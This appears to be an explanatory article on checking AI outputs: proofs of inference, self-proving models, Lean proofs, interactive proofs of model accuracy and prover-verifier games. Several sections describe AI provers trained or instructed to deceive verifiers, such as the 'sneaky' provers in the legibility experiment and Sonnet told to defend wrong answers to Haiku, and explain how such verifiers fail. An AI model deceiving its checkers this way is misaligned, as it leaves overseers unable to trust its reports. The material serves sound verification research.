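The integer version is a slightly different model. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. It correctly answers 81.8% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scores 88.0% and the original scores 88.6%.

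Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies don't serve such integer models. If a company runs its usual floating-point model, the output will sometimes differ from the integer model's, and the company then can't prove an answer it produced honestly. Solberg would reply that the company should serve the integer model. His engine generates text as fast as an 8-bit floating-point engine for a single request, and at 79% of its speed for 32 requests at once, though it takes nearly three times as long to read the prompts. So the objection is mainly about what companies are willing to deploy, and the loss of accuracy may deter them more than the loss of speed.

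Song's alternative leaves the server's software unchanged. The company records intermediate results as the model runs, commits to them, and later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation are correct to within the expected rounding error. Honest runs should pass because rounding errors don't accumulate from block to block. Tests on 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication across five models produced no false alarms.

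Sampling weakens the guarantee. If at least half of the computation is bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a company that privately retries 2⁶⁴ times has only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. The guarantee does not cover a company that cheats on less than half of the computation. Song samples three parts of the process separately, which takes 315 samples in total. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073. The full proofs so far cover small models. One for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has yet to prove that the faster version of the system keeps the weights secret.

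Other researchers also save work by sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of such a method on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that opens the values along random paths through the network, so committing to the calculation takes milliseconds. Like any spot check of an uncoded record, these methods can miss a change to a few values.

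With any method, the proof applies only to the committed weights. If the model is public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files. If it is secret, the commitment shows that the company used the same weights each time, but not that they are the weights it advertised or had tested. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is true.

### Models that prove their answers

Proving that an answer is correct requires a definition of "correct" precise enough for a program to check. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train self-proving models, which give an answer and then act as the prover in an exchange with a fixed verifier, trying to convince it that the answer is correct.

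The definition requires soundness for every input and every model, as usual, and soundness depends only on the verifier. The model itself has to give the right answer and convince the verifier only with high probability, on an input drawn at random from some distribution. This suits machine learning because training can make a model good on typical inputs but can't guarantee anything about each one.

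The researchers tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and adds the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both inputs and that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no suitable numbers would have existed, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. A single message is enough here and the soundness error is zero, though the definition also allows longer conversations with random questions.

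MIT course slides describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model holds its own conversations with the verifier, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Transcript learning works better with annotated transcripts, which also include the steps used to compute the extra numbers. With annotated transcripts, the model gave a correct answer and proved it for 96% of inputs, according to the Papernotes summary *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

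A user gains more from this 96% than from an ordinary model that is right 96% of the time. With the ordinary model, the user can't tell which 4% of the answers are wrong. With the self-proving model, the verifier rejects in the remaining 4% of cases, and the user can compute those answers another way. (Some of the rejected answers may be right, since the model can fail at the proof alone.)

The experiment does not show how far the method extends, because greatest common divisors are unusually simple to check and a person wrote the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that earlier work on proofs for machine learning generally relies on hand-written verifiers too, so they train the verifier as well as the prover. However, a trained verifier no longer comes with a soundness theorem.

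### Lean proofs and what their statements mean

The proof assistant Lean is a much broader verifier, for mathematics. Its specification is a theorem written in a formal language. Lean uses no randomness and checks a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Anyone can repeat the check later, so the proof is transferable, unlike a conversation between a prover and a verifier.

Some of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 come with a Lean proof, and others don't. Readers of a manuscript without one have to follow the whole argument, and a single wrong step may ruin it. When there is a Lean proof, a computer can check the steps, and readers can concentrate on whether the formal theorem means the same thing as the one in the manuscript.

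That is less work but not trivial, because formal definitions can differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof of the literal translation of "two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero", which is false as a mathematician would read it. A theorem may also assume conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but useless. Software specifications can go wrong in the same way. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in increasing order", so a specification for sorting must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

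Sometimes a formal theorem is correct but covers less than readers assume, as with the weaker bound in OpenAI's Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Solberg reports that Anthropic proved the soundness of FlashProve's protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it. A bug in those programs could cause them to accept a false proof without contradicting the theorem.

Readers also have to check that the proof is complete. A Lean file may use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing argument or add its own assumptions, and a program can find both. Song, for instance, reports 696 formal declarations about FlashProve-Next with no placeholders and only Lean's standard axioms.

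### Accuracy over many inputs

Most questions have no formal specification, so the best available claim may be that the model is usually right. A verifier working alone needs about 1/η² labelled examples (inputs with known correct answers) to measure the model's accuracy to within η. Measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 examples.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) studies how a prover can help a verifier. In its technique, as described in *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), the verifier sends about 1/η² unlabelled examples to the prover, which returns the labels. The verifier obtains only about 1/η labels itself, hides them from the prover, and uses them to check the replies.

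This works because each label has little effect on the average. To shift the measured accuracy by one percentage point, the prover has to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 labels, and checking 459 labels at random finds at least one of those with probability 99%.

The 2021 paper was mainly about PAC verification (for "probably approximately correct"), which checks a stronger claim. The prover offers a model h from some class, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and claims that no model in the class is much better. If the verifier accepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of h is at most ε above the best in the class. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. In a general protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier still collects about as many labelled examples as it would need to train a model itself, but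 the prover searches for the best model.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) separates the work of finding an input from the work of judging the model's answer to it. Suppose the verifier should accept a claimed score within 1 percentage point of the truth and reject one off by more than 6. The gap g between these limits is 0.05. Leaving out constant factors, the verifier judges 1/g = 20 answers and the prover judges 1/g² = 400. But the verifier must still collect about 400 inputs itself, and Couteau and colleagues prove that in general no protocol avoids this when inputs come from the real world. If a public program generates the inputs from random seeds, the verifier needs only 20, but the score then describes performance on artificial data.

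The protocol also allows the two parties to judge answers differently, as human raters do. The prover states the sample's total score and repeatedly splits it into smaller totals, and random choices among these lead to one answer. The verifier judges that answer and rejects with probability equal to the difference between its score and the prover's. An honest prover is therefore rejected only as often as the raters disagree, while a false total causes extra rejections. If the raters disagree on 1% of answers, the verifier needs about 56 judgements instead of 20, and the prover about 1,100 instead of 400. At 2.5%, the disagreement uses up the whole gap and the guarantee no longer holds.

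All of this assumes that the verifier collects its inputs after training has finished and that the model doesn't change afterwards. A customer also needs to know that the model now answering is the one that passed the test. A proof of inference can show this if both proofs refer to the same commitment. For Sable, that means testing the integer version, since the original model's scores don't carry over to it exactly.

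### Two provers and a single experiment

Even 1/η checks can be too many. To test a prediction about how two proteins interact, researchers may have to make the proteins and image them with an electron microscope. Canetti and colleagues show that in a setting they call refereed learning, one such experiment is enough to choose between two models if two provers take part and at least one is honest.

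In the basic protocol, the learner, who acts as the verifier, sends random inputs to both provers and asks each for the true answers and the two models' predictions. If the reports agree, they are correct, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the learner checks one disputed value with a single experiment or by running a model, and from then on believes the prover who was right about it.

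Comparing two models is harder when both are very accurate. If one is wrong on two inputs in a billion and the other on three, a random sample of ordinary size will almost certainly contain no errors. Only the inputs on which the models disagree matter, so the learner needs a way to draw those at random. It can ask the provers for, say, the 4,000th such input in a fixed order. If they name different inputs, they must also disagree about how many come before a given point in the order. Repeatedly narrowing that dispute, as in a debate, leads to a claim the learner can check itself.

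With about 1 + 1/ε² disagreements drawn this way, the learner picks a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, except with a small constant probability. This guarantee holds for right-or-wrong scoring when all inputs are equally likely. For other scores and distributions, the factor rises to 3 + ε. With one prover, a comparable guarantee would require the learner to find the true answer for almost every input.

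To achieve this precision, an honest prover that knows nothing about the models beforehand has to run them on every possible input, which for 40-bit inputs means about a trillion runs of each model. Canetti and colleagues prove that giving the provers the models' full code doesn't remove this problem in general, because an efficient protocol could then solve 3-SAT efficiently. The algorithms announced in October 2026 don't change this, since they still take more than polynomial time. Provers that already know something about how the models differ can do much less work. If the learner accepts a small additive error, the provers only have to run the models on a sample of inputs.

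## When the verifier is a person or a language model

The protocols so far assume that the verifier follows its instructions exactly. But people misread things and get tired, and a language model may accept a false claim because the argument for it sounds right. Such mistakes add to the soundness error. In the earlier matrix check modulo 97, a false 2 × 2 product passes one round with probability at most 1/97. If the verifier is a person who overlooks one mismatch in ten, this bound rises to about 11%.

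One response is to train the verifier on arguments from provers that try to fool it. Another is to include an upper limit on a person's error rate in the error bound.

### Prover-verifier games

Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021 to train two neural networks together, a prover and a verifier. The prover sees a claim and sends one message, and the verifier then decides whether the claim is true. Training rewards the verifier for deciding correctly, but it rewards the prover whenever the verifier accepts, even if the claim is false. The verifier should therefore learn to ignore messages that a prover could send just as easily for a false claim.

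Ideally, training reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover picks its best reply. This order matches soundness, which must hold against the prover's best strategy.

According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Anil and colleagues proved that these equilibria are exactly the valid proofs if a perfect verifier exists, one that makes no random choices and never accepts a false claim. That condition limits the result to claims that have short written proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the equilibria and the valid proofs no longer coincide once the verifier can err.

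One reason is that the game scores the verifier on its average error. Suppose 99% of claims are true, and the best available test accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A verifier that uses the test is wrong 10% of the time, while one that accepts everything is wrong 1% of the time. Training for average accuracy favours the second verifier, even though its soundness error is 1.

### The legibility experiment

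Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried the game at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted solutions that people could check. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became long and largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

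In the game, one model played two kinds of prover. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the "helpful" role and of wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. The main verifier was a model trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation.

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
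2. They trained a fresh prover against this verifier, and stopped when the sneaky solutions scored as high as the helpful ones.

Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often. They were correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

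The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new provers trained only in the sneaky role. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover never became robust, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

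Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that solutions written for a small model to check also became easier for people to check. The later sneaky solutions also seemed harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design flaws the researchers acknowledge.

### When an equilibrium is a valid proof

Hammond and Adam-Day let the prover and verifier exchange several messages and score them on their worst cases, to restore the link between equilibria and proofs. Let C be the largest probability with which the verifier rejects a true claim, and S the largest probability with which it accepts a false one. The verifier tries to minimise C + S, while the prover tries to minimise C − S, which means getting every claim accepted.

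They call a proof system valid if C + S is below 1. A verifier that ignores the conversation can't achieve this. If it always accepts, C is 0 and S is 1, and if it tosses a coin, both are 1/2. Their theorem says that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of this game, with suitable tolerances. Roughly, a verifier that commits first can bring C + S below 1 because a valid system exists. It can't rely on a weak prover to do so, because the prover chooses its best reply.

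The theorem doesn't show that training will find such an equilibrium. The worst case is taken over every possible input, while training uses a finite set of examples, and finding the prover's best reply is itself a hard problem. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third network to search for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, and updating the prover faster than the verifier so that it stays close to its best reply. Their experiments used simpler training methods.

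The first experiment used 10,000 random graphs with about ten points each. The verifier was too limited to tell all the graphs apart by itself, but it learned to classify pairs almost perfectly by questioning the prover. A simple strategy is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for a similar point in the other. In the 2021 game, where the verifier can't ask questions, its accuracy didn't improve.

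The second experiment used Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and GPT-4o was the prover. After eight rounds of training, the new protocol and a two-prover version of it raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

To measure worst-case performance, the researchers ran each test program ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this count than the verifier trained alone. But the count can miss serious weaknesses. A buggy program that fools the verifier half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of fooling it in all ten runs, yet that program alone makes the soundness error at least 1/2.

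### Provers that the verifier has never met

If a trained verifier rejects 10,000 false claims in a row from one prover, its error rate against that prover, on that mix of claims, is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but another prover may still fool it. In each round of the legibility experiment, the verifier had trained on the solutions of all the earlier provers, and a new prover still learned to write wrong solutions that scored as high as correct ones. Later provers needed more training steps, which is useful if attackers have small budgets. But no theorem guarantees a minimum number of steps, whereas for hashed proofs the random oracle bound sets a minimum on the attacker's work. An attacker with a copy of the verifier can search in private and submit only the argument that works.

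Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one, and they acknowledge that even then there is no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers. Hammond and Adam-Day likewise warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety. Self-proving models avoid the problem by training only the prover and using a human-written verifier.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

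Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a soundness theorem for a human verifier. A person reviews one fixed claim by asking a language model for details and checking them, and has time for at most T checks. Whoever designs the review must supply two bounds for each check:

- q is the largest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the model answers.
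- c is the smallest probability that the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the model has said so far.

A false claim fails at least when the person makes no mistake and the check exposes it, which has probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most

q′ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This treats every mistake by the person as if it let the false claim through.

The person keeps a running score M, which starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the person divides M by q′. If the claim fails a check, M drops to 0 and the person rejects it. The person accepts as soon as M reaches 1/ε, where ε is an error level chosen in advance, and rejects if the checks run out first. With q′ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, each pass doubles M, so the person accepts at the seventh pass, when M reaches 128 and exceeds the threshold of 100.

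The probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most ε. When the claim is false, a check changes the score M to M/q′ with probability at most q′ and otherwise sets it to 0, so the average score after the check is at most q′ × M/q′ = M. The average therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, however the model adapts its answers. Let p be the probability that M ever reaches 1/ε. The review stops there and M is never negative, so the average final score is at least p/ε. Since that average is at most 1, p is at most ε.

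The checks don't have to be independent, because the bounds q and c must hold whatever happened earlier. The proof doesn't assume that the model is honest, but a good chance of accepting true claims requires honesty and a third bound, a, the smallest probability that the model gives an adequate answer. If n passes are enough to reach the threshold, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

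### Checking a conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a conference organiser who asks a model to schedule ten sessions. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, which amounts to 100 requirements. Each session has one requirement, that it suits its speakers and its room. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions has two, that they don't clash over a room and that they don't clash over a speaker. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.

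Suppose Lee gives the keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that covers these two sessions, no answer can hide the overlap. But if this is the only conflict, the organiser has only a 1 in 100 chance of drawing that requirement, so q is 0.99.

If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, q′ is 0.991, and an error level of 5% requires 332 passes. The guaranteed probability of accepting a correct schedule is then 0.9³³², or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The same weakness arises when a verifier spot-checks an uncoded record for one false step.

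The organiser would probably rather follow up suspicious entries than draw at random. The theorem still applies if a fixed share of the checks remains random, but the follow-up questions don't count towards its guarantee, because the model's answers could steer them away from the conflict. If 20% of the checks are random, the review needs 1,663 passes.

Checking the full list once works better, as long as the organiser rarely makes mistakes. If each check is 90% reliable, a schedule with a conflict passes up to 10% of the time, and the chance of making no mistake in 100 checks is below 0.003%. If a tool that displays the two entries side by side raised reliability to 99.9%, a schedule with a conflict would pass at most 0.1% of the time, and a correct one would pass at least 90% of the time.

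### Why more checks can make a review worse

Each extra check makes a false claim more likely to be rejected, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. If a false claim passes each check with probability 0.5, seven checks reduce the chance of accepting it to below 1%, since 0.5⁷ is 1/128. For a true claim to be accepted 90% of the time, it must then pass each check with probability about 0.985, because 0.985⁷ is about 0.90.

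The table shows how quickly this gets harder as the person becomes less reliable, assuming that q is 0.5 and that the model always answers true claims adequately.

| Checks carried out correctly (c) | Checks needed for an error below 1% | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 100% |
| 99% | 7 | 93% |
| 98.5% | 7 | 90% |
| 95% | 8 | 66% |
| 90% | 8 | 43% |
| 80% | 10 | 11% |

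Part of the difficulty comes from rejecting a claim at its first failed check. Setting a pass mark below 100% helps, as it does with the colour-sighted prover who sometimes misspeaks. If the reviewer is 90% reliable, a review that requires 24 passes out of 30 checks accepts a false claim at most 0.4% of the time and a true one at least 97% of the time. But this takes nearly four times as many checks, and a tired reviewer may not stay 90% reliable throughout.

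Zhang and colleagues model this by letting c depend on expertise, on the effort available for each check, and on how much the person has to keep in mind. In their example, a person checks a product of two 20 × 20 matrices and wants to accept at most 5% of false products and reject at most 10% of true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact check, but the person's assumed chance of making a mistake is 6.2%, which is too high. Five rounds of Freivalds' check with the same total effort meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false products and at least 91% of true ones. Four rounds accept too many false products, and six no longer guarantee accepting 90% of true ones.

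These figures depend on difficulty ratings that Zhang and colleagues chose. The direct multiplication also meets both targets if they halve its assumed difficulty.

The value of c is the weakest point in applying the theorem. It has to hold against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a confusing layout. A trial in which people carried out 98.5% of checks correctly on average would not establish c = 0.985, because a dishonest model could search for the presentation that people misread most often. Zhang and colleagues had no human participants in their experiments, so they have no measured value of c.

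### How language models do as verifiers

In *Trust but Verify* (May 2026), the same three researchers, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, had tested a looser form of this dialogue with a language model on each side. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five subclaims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest subclaim, and the exchange usually lasts at most 12 turns. An answer counts as confident if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

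They used two sets of very hard questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The other set is 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many fields.

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Confident answers | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
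| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, must challenge first | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| HLE | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

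On GPQA, confident answers were correct more often than the rest for every pair. On HLE, the order was reversed for Sonnet and Haiku. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. (The figures for Opus deserve caution, because Zhang and colleagues later noted that the records for that pair don't show whether the prover changed its answer.)

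Checking whether Sonnet gives the same answer eight times is much simpler and did about as well. On GPQA, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. The dialogue with Haiku needs only three to six model calls, and it makes partly different mistakes. On the 54% of questions where both methods were confident, using the stricter Haiku, 96.3% of the answers were correct.

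### Accuracy among accepted answers can mislead

A verifier can look good in the table because its prover is rarely wrong. Zhang and colleagues' September paper separates the results by whether the prover's first answer was correct. The last column is the acceptance rate when that answer was correct divided by the rate when it was wrong. When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by this ratio.

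| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 4.5 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 12 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 1.5 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 0.8 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 2.0 |

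Gemini 3.1 Pro started with 190 of 198 answers correct, so accepting every answer would have been 96% accurate, close to Flash-Lite's 97.3%. Flash-Lite accepted three of the eight wrong answers, but eight is too few to estimate a reliable rate. By contrast, seven checks that meet the theorem's requirements, with the 0.5 and 90% figures above, would multiply the odds by at least 115.

The two papers report different results for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA. In the September paper, 108 of the 198 answers were confident, and 93.5% of those were correct. In the May paper, a larger share of answers were confident, and 84.2% of those were correct.

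### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

An honest prover that makes mistakes is a weak test of soundness, so Zhang and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 as a deliberately dishonest prover on all 198 GPQA questions. They gave it the correct answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku 4.5, the verifier, was not told about the deception and accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When Sonnet's instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence had to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%). This difference could easily be chance.

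These rates are averages over questions, but soundness concerns the claim on which the verifier does worst. On some questions, any wrong answer may be easy to refute. When Sonnet was honestly mistaken, Haiku accepted 14.9% of its wrong answers, probably because those came from harder questions. The researchers ran each lying prover only once per question, so we can't tell whether Haiku would accept the same 18 wrong answers every time or only occasionally.

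The experiments also tried only two ways of lying, and both relied on a written instruction. A prover trained against Haiku, like the sneaky provers in the legibility experiment, might lie much more successfully. Haiku chose its own challenges and could accept without making any, so no bound like q applies to its checks. In the schedule review, the random draw provides that bound regardless of how the model answers.

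Giving the prover more attempts after a rejection, as in the test with GPT-5.5-pro, would help a liar too. If each attempt independently had a 9.1% chance of success, a liar with six attempts would succeed 44% of the time. Sedoc and colleagues do not claim that their protocol is sound. They assume that the prover defends the answer it thinks best, and note that a strategic prover could defeat the method.
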